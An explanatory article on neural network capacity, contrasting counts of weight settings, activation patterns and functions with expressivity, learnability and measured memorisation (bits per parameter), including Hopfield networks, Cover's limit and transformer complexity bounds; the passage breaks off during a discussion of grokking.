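# Why counting a network's possible states says little about what it will learn

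## What can be counted in a network, and what one might want to know

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets them through many small corrections, until the program's outputs come close to examples of what its developers want. Chatbots, image classifiers and game-playing programs are all trained with some version of this procedure. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2024 language model with 8 billion parameters, which take up about 32 gigabytes on disk. At 32 bits each, those parameters have 2^256,000,000,000 possible combinations of values.

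Some people cite numbers of this size as evidence that a big enough network can learn anything. Others compare a network's size with the far larger number of situations a person can handle, and conclude that no network will catch up. Both arguments are hard to assess without first establishing what someone has counted and what they want to learn from it.

### How a network computes, and how training changes it

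The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the products together with one further parameter called the bias, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. Under one common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, a positive total passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b)

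Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. Every layer before the last is called a hidden layer. A yes-or-no question needs only one output unit, and a positive total means yes.

A weight setting assigns a value to every parameter in a network. With the weight setting fixed, the network computes one function, so a given input always produces the same output.

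A training example is an input paired with the right answer, its label. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels across the training examples, so a lower loss means a better fit. Gradient descent, the standard way of lowering it, starts from a random weight setting. It works out for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. In symbols,

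θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ is the current weight setting, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss and η is the step size. In practice developers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at a time. Either way, the procedure uses only the slopes at the current setting. It does not work through the alternatives one by one, and a run of a million steps visits about a million weight settings however many exist.

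Developers usually want a low loss on the training examples only as a means to generalisation, which is the network's performance on examples that they did not use in training.

### Four things to count

The most obvious things to count are the possible weight settings. If a network has p parameters and the computer stores each in b bits, there are 2^(pb) possible bit patterns. This count depends on the number format as much as on the network, since using twice as many bits for each parameter squares it.

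One can also count the on/off patterns of the units. A ReLU unit is off when it outputs zero and on otherwise. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines an activation pattern as a choice of on or off for every unit. On any region of inputs that share a pattern, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so theorists use the number of patterns as a measure of how complex the network's function is. A network with H units has 2^H conceivable patterns, but far fewer occur. For networks with random weights and n inputs, Hanin and Rolnick estimate an average of at most about Hⁿ/n! when H is much larger than n, and in their experiments the number stayed close to that level during training. For 80 units and 7 inputs, the estimate is roughly 4 billion patterns, compared with 2^80, or about 10^24, conceivable ones.

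Networks that read a sequence one item at a time also have memory states that can be counted. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size internal summary of what it has read and updates it with each new item. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) treats the possible summaries as a finite set S, which gives the network log₂|S| bits of memory. A summary of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 2^32,000 possible states, which by the paper's reckoning is enough to hold at least 2,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000. The memory state changes from one input to the next while the parameters stay fixed, so the number of possible memory states does not determine the number of possible weight settings.

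A count of memory states can be enough to show that a network cannot do a task. If a network has fewer memory states than there are strings of a given length, at least two of those strings must leave it in the same state, and from then on it cannot tell them apart. Jelassi and colleagues use this to prove that fixed-memory networks cannot reliably copy random strings that carry more bits than their memory can hold. The limit does not apply to transformers, the design behind most current language models, because their working memory grows with the length of the input. But Jelassi and colleagues also point out that a network with enough memory for the whole string may still not learn to use that memory to store it.

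Finally, one can count functions, the distinct ways of assigning outputs to inputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes each weight setting to the function it computes. Many weight settings can compute the same function, and it is easiest to see how many in a network small enough to count completely.

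### A network with 2,001 parameters

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with 7 binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. Each unit in the first hidden layer has 7 weights and a bias, which makes 320 parameters for the layer. Each unit in the second has 40 weights and a bias, which makes another 1,640. The output unit adds 41, for a total of 2,001 parameters.

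At 32 bits each, these parameters have 2^64,032 possible bit patterns. (Some patterns in the usual 32-bit format stand for infinity or for an invalid number. Leaving them out takes only about 11 off the exponent.)

The number of functions is much smaller. Seven binary inputs can form 2^7 = 128 strings. A Boolean function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each string, so it can be written as a table of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such tables, or about 3 × 10^38. Dividing the number of bit patterns by the number of functions gives an average of 2^63,904 bit patterns per function.

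Some of this duplication comes from the ordering of the hidden units. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight setting but not the function. The units of the two layers have 40! × 40! possible orderings, or about 2^318. This explains only a tiny part of the duplication. Most of the rest arises because the output is only 0 or 1, so small changes to the parameters usually leave all 128 outputs unchanged.

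An average of 2^63,904 settings per function is possible whether all functions have equal shares or a handful take almost every setting. Valle Pérez and colleagues found very unequal shares when they sampled settings at random. The average also depends on choices that have little to do with what the network can do. For example, using 16 bits per parameter would give 2^32,016 bit patterns, but there would still be 2^128 functions.

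The same network has 80 hidden units, so it has 2^80 conceivable on/off patterns, but with any one setting of the weights at most 128 of them can occur, one for each input string. It has no memory states because it carries nothing over from one input to the next.

The parameter count on its own is slippery too. In an MIT lecture, Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, asked students to consider the function

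h(x) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ f(x) + (1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰) g(x)

and then asked how many parameters it has and whether that matters. Suppose f is an enormous network and g a tiny one. Then h has an enormous number of parameters and behaves, for all practical purposes, like the tiny network.

### Five questions about the same network

Isola's lecture separates three questions about a trained network: how good the best available weight setting is (approximation), how well training lowers the loss (optimisation), and how much performance on new data differs from performance on the training data (generalisation). A slightly finer division is useful for arguments about capacity.

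A network's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute with at least one setting of its weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that this set, for the 2,001-parameter network, contains almost all of the 2^128 Boolean functions. A function belongs to the set even if no known method would find weights that compute it.

Storage capacity is the number of bits of arbitrary data that a trained network can hold. The data must be arbitrary, such as labels decided by coin flips, because a short rule could replace data with a pattern. The small network can hold at most 128 bits of such labels, one for each input string, even though its parameters occupy 64,032 bits. Larger networks with more possible inputs also hold far fewer bits than their parameters occupy. The language models that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings held about 3.6 bits per parameter.

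Learnability concerns whether the training method, such as gradient descent, can find a good weight setting in a feasible number of steps. The term is also used in other ways. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) follows a textbook tradition that defines learnability by the number of examples a learner needs, and adds computing time as a further condition on efficient learning. Its example of AES, a widely used encryption function, shows why computing time should be considered separately. A computer that has the key can easily compute AES, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn the function from pairs of inputs and outputs without the key.

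Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs to reach a given error on new inputs. Suppose the small network trains on 64 of the 128 input strings and gets them all right. Each of the other 64 entries in the table could still be 0 or 1. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) note in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training examples perfectly. For any string outside the training set, half of these functions output 0 and half output 1. A learner that picked one of them uniformly at random would, on average, get half of the unseen strings right.

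So any learner that does better must favour some of those functions over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. (The term has nothing to do with the bias parameter of a unit.) *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes hard biases, which rule functions out, from soft ones, which only rank them. Its running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that rises steeply with the power of x. The polynomial can fit very complicated data, but if the data lie on a straight line, the penalty favours that line over the countless wigglier curves through the same points. The penalty is a soft bias because it removes no function from the set the polynomial can express.

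### Parity as a test case

Parity functions are especially useful for keeping these questions apart. Each is defined by a choice of input bits, and outputs 1 if the number of ones among those bits is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, if the chosen bits are the first, third and fourth, the input 1010110 has two ones among them, so the output is 0. Changing any one of the chosen bits reverses the output, while changing any other bit has no effect. With seven input bits there are 2^7 = 128 possible choices, including the empty one, so 128 of the 2^128 Boolean functions are parities.

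Parities are easy for a network to express. A parity depends only on how many of the chosen bits are ones. As that number grows, the parity alternates between 0 and 1, and a few ReLU units can reproduce this zigzag. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) shows that a single hidden layer is enough if it has one more unit than there are chosen bits, so eight units are enough for the parity of all seven inputs.

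Learning a parity also takes few examples, at least if the learner knows that the target is a parity. Each example then gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, that constrains which input bits the parity includes. With d input bits, a number of random examples proportional to d is enough to identify the included bits, and Gaussian elimination finds them quickly. Gradient descent on ordinary networks still has difficulty with parities over many bits. This is a failure of learnability, because the networks can express these parities and the data are sufficient to identify them.

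### The form of a capacity argument

A capacity argument starts from a count and concludes that AI systems will or will not learn to do some task. The count may be of parameters, weight settings or functions, or of something outside the network, such as the situations a person can deal with. The argument needs a premise that links that kind of count to that kind of outcome, but people who make these arguments often leave it unstated.

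The missing premise differs from case to case. If someone concludes that training will produce a function because some weight setting computes it, they are assuming that gradient descent finds whatever the network can express. Inferring how many examples a learner must see from the number of possible situations requires assuming that what it learns about one situation helps little with the next.

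Zhao describes as widespread, and disputes, the hopeful belief that neural networks with the newest hardware and internet-scale data will eventually solve any problem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that the resources needed to learn human-like behaviour from data become astronomical as situations grow more complex. They conclude that systems built in the next few decades will almost certainly be nothing like a human mind, which reassures people who worry about human-level AI.

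## Expressivity: what some setting of the weights can compute

The best-known result about expressivity is the universal approximation theorem of 1989. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the list of n inputs, wⱼ·x + bⱼ is hidden unit j's total, σ is the function the unit applies to that total, and αⱼ is the weight on the unit's output. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for every continuous σ that is sigmoidal, meaning that σ(t) approaches 1 as t rises without limit and 0 as t falls without limit. For any continuous function f on the unit cube, where each input lies between 0 and 1, and any error ε > 0, there is a finite number of units N and a setting of the weights such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube.

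Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently proved a version that holds on any closed and bounded set of inputs, not just the cube. It allows σ to have jumps, as long as σ never decreases and runs from 0 to 1. ReLU does not qualify directly, because its output grows without limit, but the difference of two ReLU units does. For example, max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) is 0 for negative t, rises to 1 at t = 1 and stays there. So the theorem holds for ReLU networks too, with at most twice as many hidden units.

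### Width, weights and the edge of the region

The theorem puts no limit on the number of units. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", and a simple count confirms this for Boolean functions. A network can compute at most one function per weight setting, and the 8-billion-parameter language model mentioned earlier has 2^256,000,000,000 settings. There are 2^(2^38) Boolean functions of 38 inputs, and 2^38 is about 275 billion, so a network with that many settings can compute fewer than one in 2^18,000,000,000 of these functions.

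Almost all of the functions it misses are tables with no pattern, which nobody would want to compute. Smoother functions can need much smaller networks. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered functions that do not oscillate too much, meaning that a certain average over the frequencies in their Fourier transform is bounded. For these, the average squared error of the best network with N hidden units falls at least as fast as 1/N. The necessary width depends on the function and can't be worked out from the universal approximation theorem.

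The theorem also gives no way to find the weights. Cybenko proved it by assuming that the networks fail to approximate some continuous function and deriving a contradiction, without constructing a network. Hornik and colleagues recognized this limit, concluding that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. Hornik (1991) extended the theorem to other choices of σ but described it more loosely, writing in the abstract that continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly over compact input sets", although the result concerns only the existence of suitable weights.

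The restriction to a bounded region also matters. Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer matches the sine curve to within 0.01 for inputs from 0 to 100. Each hidden unit bends the network's graph at one point at most, so beyond the last bend the graph is a straight line, while the sine curve keeps oscillating. Adding units can extend the match to inputs as large as 1,000 or 10,000, but no finite number of units can match the curve that closely for all inputs.

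### Linear regions and the tent map

A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. Each piece covers a set of inputs called a linear region, where the function follows a single linear formula. With a single input number, the regions are intervals, and one hidden layer of m units can produce at most m + 1 of them.

Depth can multiply the pieces. The tent map is a function on the numbers from 0 to 1 that two ReLU units can compute:

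T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1, so its graph has two pieces. If a second copy of T takes this output as its input, it receives every value from 0 to 1 on each half of the interval, in reverse order on the second half. Each half therefore produces a complete tent, which makes four pieces in total, and each further copy doubles the number. Ten layers of two units give 2^10 = 1,024 pieces with 61 parameters. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units, and more than 3,000 parameters, to produce the same graph.

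The ten-layer network can also compute the parity of 1,024 input bits. If x is the number of ones divided by 1,024, the output is 0 when the number of ones is even and 1 when it is odd. This takes 20 hidden units, while the single-layer construction in the previous section would take 1,025.

This works only because the weights fit together exactly. If each tent reached a height just below ½ instead of 1, the second copy would never receive an input large enough to reach its bend, and ten layers would still produce only two pieces.

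Hanin and Rolnick studied how many activation regions networks have when their weights are random. An activation region is a set of inputs that share an on/off pattern, and a network always has at least as many of these as it has linear regions. Earlier work by Matus Telgarsky and others had shown that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but the average for random weights does not. The estimate given earlier, Hⁿ/n! for H units and n inputs, depends on the number of units but not on how many layers they form. With one input it is about H, so a network shaped like the tent example but with random weights would typically have around 20 regions.

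A unit creates a new boundary wherever its total crosses zero. To create many boundaries, the total has to cross zero many times, which takes either very steep slopes or careful coordination between layers. Hanin and Rolnick argue that random weights rarely produce these conditions and that they are hard to reach by gradient descent.

Their theorem assumes moderate slopes and well-spread biases. Training could in principle break both assumptions, so they also counted regions during training. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units on images of handwritten digits, and the number of regions along a line through the input space stayed close to the predicted 96, even when many of the labels were random. They then trained the same design to memorise random binary labels for random points in a plane, a harder task where extra regions would help. The predicted number of regions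 was 96²/2 = 4,608. The count rose as the network memorised more, but only by a small factor, and training failed when the task became too hard. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference.

The networks were small, and the number of regions is a crude measure of what a function can do. Still, the number never grew exponentially, even in tests that favoured large numbers of regions. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more by making networks easier to train than by making them more expressive.

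### How many examples trained networks fit

A more direct test is how many examples a network can fit perfectly. A linear regression model with d coefficients can generally fit any d data points, and researchers often assume that neural networks can also fit about as many examples as they have parameters.

Some weight settings do far better than that. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, construct networks that reproduce any labels on N points with a number of parameters proportional to √(N log N), provided the points are not too close together. For a million points, the formula gives about 3,700, before multiplying by a constant. The construction packs the positions and labels of many points into the binary digits of a single number, and later layers read the digits. For a million points, that number would be thousands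 of digits long, while ordinary training uses 32 bits or fewer for each parameter.

Training achieves much less. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a small set of examples, then retrained them from scratch on larger and larger sets until they could no longer fit every example. They checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, so that an unfinished run would not count as a failure. The networks usually fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters. With random labels, the number of examples they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count, and a network with 8-bit parameters fitted about one example for every four parameters.

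Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across a whole image, could fit more images than they had parameters when the labels were correct, which is possible because correct labels follow patterns. With correct labels, stochastic gradient descent also fitted more examples than gradient descent on the full dataset, but this advantage vanished when the labels were random. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that you cannot predict how many examples a network can fit from its parameter count alone.

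Two later studies also used random labels. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small transformers memorised about 0.78 more bits for each additional parameter. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) found that doubling the number of randomly labelled images raised the width that convolutional networks needed by about a third. Since the number of parameters in such networks grows roughly with the square of the width, that means about 1.7 times as many parameters.

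The studies' results conflict on images of random noise. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that replacing real images with noise let networks fit more examples, whereas Attri and Guth found noise the hardest case to fit. The difference may come from the training. Attri and Guth stopped each run after 100 passes through the data, and some of their runs on noise were unstable, while the earlier team trained until the loss reached a minimum.

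### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists usually ask what a single language model can compute on inputs of every length. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small ReLU network then processes each token separately. A longer input requires more parallel computation, but the number of layers, and so the number of consecutive steps, stays the same.

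*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The gates include AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length.

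*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its arithmetic uses a number of bits proportional to log n for an input of n tokens. This allows reasonable precision, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical levels. The limit comes from the parallel design that makes transformers fast to train, so other designs built for massive parallelism will probably have similar limits.

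Theorists rely on a conjecture to name problems outside TC⁰. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), another survey, gives two examples, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations in modular arithmetic. These are at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, as complexity theorists generally believe, no transformer can solve these problems in one pass at every length. A particular transformer might still solve every case up to some length, and a deeper one might handle longer inputs.

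Parity is in TC⁰, so this bound does not exclude it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) shows that the minimum number of layers a transformer needs to compute it is two. The argument uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For the parity of n bits this is n, the highest possible value. For a one-layer transformer it grows only slightly faster than √n, so beyond some input length the transformer cannot compute parity. Known two-layer solutions rely on unusual features, such as position markers that depend on the total length of the input. The paper also gives a four-layer construction that does not need such features.

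### Writing down intermediate steps

These limits apply to a single pass, which produces one token. Most current language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer (chain of thought). Each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text serves as extra memory and each pass adds more sequential computation.

This helps a model compute parity, for example. Given the bits 1011, the model can write the parity so far after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step requires only the previous answer and the next bit, however long the input is.

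*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) analyzes how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute, and the 2023 survey adds the results for polynomial and unlimited numbers of steps. The finite automaton in the third row of the table is a machine that has a fixed number of memory states and reads its input one symbol at a time.

| Steps on an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
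|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can, but nothing outside the context-sensitive languages, a class that corresponds to memory proportional to n |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can compute, given unlimited time and memory |

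Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that once the number of steps is at least n, even a small increase makes more problems solvable. For example, some problems are solvable with about n^2.02 steps but not with about n². Their proof assumes precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length, including the written steps.

### Recurrent networks and Turing machines

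A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can. Only idealised recurrent networks are Turing-complete, though people often use the term for recurrent networks in general.

A recurrent network with finite precision has a fixed number of memory states, so it is a finite automaton however long it runs. For example, it cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets is balanced, because the number of open brackets can exceed the number of states available to count them.

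The usual way around this is to allow numbers with unlimited precision. One number x can then store a stack of bits, with 1, 0, 1 stored as the binary fraction 0.101. To put a new bit b on top, the network replaces x with (x + b)/2, and to remove it, the network computes 2x − b. Two such stacks can simulate a tape, one for each side of the machine's current position. But each bit takes one binary digit, so a 32-bit number can hold at most 32. The network also needs unlimited time. If it must answer as soon as it has read the input, it gets only n steps for n symbols, and many computations take longer.

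A transformer can use the text it writes as a Turing machine's tape if that text can grow without limit, so its numbers need far fewer digits than if they had to store the tape. A neural network with finite memory is not Turing-complete, but neither is a laptop or any other physical computer. A recurrent network with 2^32,000 memory states can count far more brackets than anyone could type.

### When a function is or is not expressible

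If no setting of a network's weights computes a function, then no amount of data or training will make that network compute it exactly. But a proof that no such setting exists applies only under its own conditions. For example, adding a second layer makes it possible to compute parity, and writing out intermediate steps takes a transformer beyond TC⁰. Many of these proofs also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a network that must fail on some inputs may still be right on every input it is given.

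If some setting of the weights computes the function, a failure to learn it must have another cause. People designed the weights of the tent network, Yang and Yang's memorising network and the four-layer parity transformer by hand. Gradient descent starting from random weights may not find anything equivalent, and for parities over many bits it usually does not.

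## Storage capacity: how many bits a network can hold

Counting states is most useful for storage, where it gives a limit that holds for every network and every training method. The argument is the one already used for copying with a fixed-size memory. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states. If it must record which of M messages arrived, and M is larger than 2^b, then by the pigeonhole principle at least two messages share a state, and at least one of them will be recalled incorrectly.

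The same reasoning limits how much lucky guessing can help. Each state leads to one answer, so at most 2^b of the M messages can come back correctly. If all messages are equally likely, the chance of success is at most 2^b/M, and this limit halves with every extra bit in the message.

A trained network's memory is the setting of its weights. The 8-billion-parameter language model from the first section occupies 256 billion bits, so no training method could make it hold more than 256 billion bits of random data. This limit concerns data that could have turned out differently. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) points out that it can't apply to one fixed dataset, because a programmer could write that dataset into the network's design and need no parameters at all.

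The pigeonhole limit is only a ceiling, and some networks stay far below it.

### A thousand units, 138 memories

The Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, is a simple model of memory. It has N units that each take the value +1 or −1, and a weight connects every pair. A memory is a pattern of N values, and the network's task is to restore a stored pattern from a damaged copy. The units update one at a time. Each one adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the connecting weights, and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The standard way to set the weights, called the Hebb rule, is

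w_ij = ξ_i¹ξ_j¹ + ξ_i²ξ_j² + … + ξ_i^K ξ_j^K

where ξ_i^μ is the value of unit i in pattern μ and K is the number of patterns.

A network of 1,000 units has 2^1000 activity states, and any of them could be a memory, but the network can hold only about 138 random patterns at once. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated this limit, which is about 0.138N patterns for N units, with a few percent of errors. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* reviews their work.

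The patterns interfere with each other. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern contributes about N to each unit's total, with the correct sign. Every other pattern contributes a random amount of typical size √N, and together they contribute about √(KN). With 138 patterns, the correct contribution is about 2.7 times the typical size of the interference, so few units flip. Each flipped unit adds to the interference, and with slightly more patterns, these errors cause more and more units to flip. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) explains that above the critical number, the network loses all its patterns at once.

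The 138 patterns contain about 138,000 bits, and the network has 499,500 connections, so it stores about 0.28 bits per weight. Each weight is a sum of 138 terms that are +1 or −1, so it has 139 possible values and takes up about 7.1 bits. The network therefore stores about 4% of the pigeonhole limit.

### Cover's limit of two patterns per weight

Much of this loss comes from the Hebb rule. A pattern is stable only if each unit computes its own value correctly from the values of the others. *Neural networks* (2023) explains that finding the best possible weights therefore reduces to finding how many random patterns a single unit can label correctly.

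Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, answered this for a unit that outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of w₁x₁ + … + w_Nx_N. Let D(P, N) be the number of ways that such a unit can label P patterns. Now add one more pattern. For every labelling the unit could already produce, it can give the new pattern at least one of the two labels. It can give either label only if some weights produce the old labelling and make the new pattern's total exactly zero. That condition uses up one degree of freedom, leaving the same problem with N − 1 weights. So

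D(P + 1, N) = D(P, N) + D(P, N − 1)

and repeated use of this rule gives

D(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)]

provided that no N of the patterns are linearly dependent, which is almost certain for patterns drawn from a continuous distribution. When P = 2N, the bracket contains exactly half of the binomial coefficients for 2N − 1, so D is exactly half of the 2^(2N) possible labellings. For a unit with 1,000 weights, the change around this point is abrupt. It can produce all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 patterns, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200.

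Cover therefore put the capacity at two patterns per weight, which is two bits per weight because each pattern has a one-bit label. It also means that a Hopfield network of 1,000 units could keep nearly 2,000 patterns stable instead of 138, if its weights were optimal and could differ between the two directions of a connection.

Cover's weights can have unlimited precision, so the pigeonhole principle sets no limit on their capacity, yet that capacity is only two bits per weight. When each weight can take only two values, the pigeonhole limit is one bit per weight, and *Neural networks* gives the capacity as about 0.83 bits per weight. Increasing the precision from one bit to infinitely many therefore raises the capacity less than threefold.

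### Dense associative memories

Another way to store more patterns is to change the energy, a quantity that falls or stays the same at each update until the network settles. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, studied energies of the form

E = −[F(m₁) + F(m₂) + … + F(m_K)]

where m_μ measures how closely the current state matches pattern μ. F(x) = x² gives the original Hopfield network. With x³ or a higher power, the closest pattern counts for much more than the others, so they interfere less. For recall without errors, Krotov and Hopfield estimate a capacity of N/(2 ln N) patterns with the square and N²/(6 ln N) with the cube. For 1,000 units, that is about 72 patterns and 24,000 patterns. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) proves that an exponential F makes the capacity grow exponentially with the number of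 units.

These networks still obey the pigeonhole limit, because their energy function contains the patterns themselves. Storing 24,000 patterns of 1,000 bits takes 24 million stored values, compared with half a million weights in the original network. The sharper energy lets the same units retrieve more patterns, but those patterns still have to be stored. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) reports that the capacity of one earlier design grows at most in proportion to the number of additional hidden units. The capacity of the paper's own network grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. At ordinary precision, its weights could not hold that many arbitrary patterns, so the patterns must share structure.

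### Measuring bits per parameter

No formula like Cover's gives the capacity of a deep network trained by gradient descent, so researchers measure it. They train a network on random data whose information content they know exactly, and check how much of it the network can reproduce. They repeat this with more data until the amount reproduced stops rising.

For *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) trained six types of recurrent network to memorize random yes-or-no labels for random inputs. For each type and size, they tried at least a thousand combinations of training settings and kept the best result. All six had similar capacities, and the simplest stored slightly more than the elaborate designs that practitioners preferred. But on more difficult tasks, such as adding numbers written as text, the simplest type was much harder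 to train. Collins and colleagues concluded that many reported differences between recurrent designs reflect ease of training more than capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These attributes and the person's gender carry about 47.6 bits per person. The researchers trained language models on sentences stating these facts and counted only the bits in the facts. Morris and colleagues used random sequences instead of sentences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so carried 704 bits.

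Two 2026 studies adapted that method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applied it to transformers with about 5,000 to 21,000 parameters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied it to LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights that developers train on top of a language model whose own weights stay fixed.

| Study | Network | Random data | Bits per trained parameter |
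|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Recurrent networks | Yes-or-no labels | 3 to 6, about 5 on average |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Language models | Facts about imaginary people | About 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Language models | Token sequences | About 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Very small transformers | Single-token labels | About 0.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | LoRA adapters | Token sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |

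Some of the variation comes from training length. Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models that saw each fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as many useful bits as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker before the useful text raised that to about half.

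The figure for the very small transformers is probably low because the researchers used two training methods that make memorising harder. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and strong weight decay pulls the weights towards zero.

Capacity also depends on where the parameters are. Tan and colleagues compared adapters with about 37,000 parameters each and found that those attached to the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while those attached to the attention layers stored 2.03. An adapter on an untrained model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter because the model's outputs were too small to express a confident prediction. After the researchers added one trainable number that scaled up the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, so it didn't need a trained model's features.

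Higher numerical precision adds little capacity. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li could round trained weights to 8 bits without losing capacity, although rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. These figures are all lower bounds, since a better training method might store more. Counting the possible weight settings of a network with 32-bit parameters gives 32 bits per parameter, about eight times the measured capacity.

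### When there is more data than room

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues note that one such model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could hold about one bit for every 500 tokens.

Training a network on more random data than it can hold does not increase how much it memorises. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the number of memorised bits levelled off. When the dataset was several times their capacity, some of Tan and colleagues' adapters ended up with no measurable memory of any sequence.

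Ordinary text has patterns that a network can use. Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages and found that performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a network without room for every example has to rely on what the examples have in common. With the largest datasets, their models completed passages from the training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so memorisation no longer explained the correct completions.

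This might suggest that networks generalise only when they run out of storage capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested a related idea about grokking, which is a delay between fitting the training examples and generalising to new ones. One would expect networks to grok once they are large enough to memorise the training set. The task was division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching a prime p. For p = 113, the training set was half of all possible problems, or 6,328 examples. Memorising their answers takes about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter.

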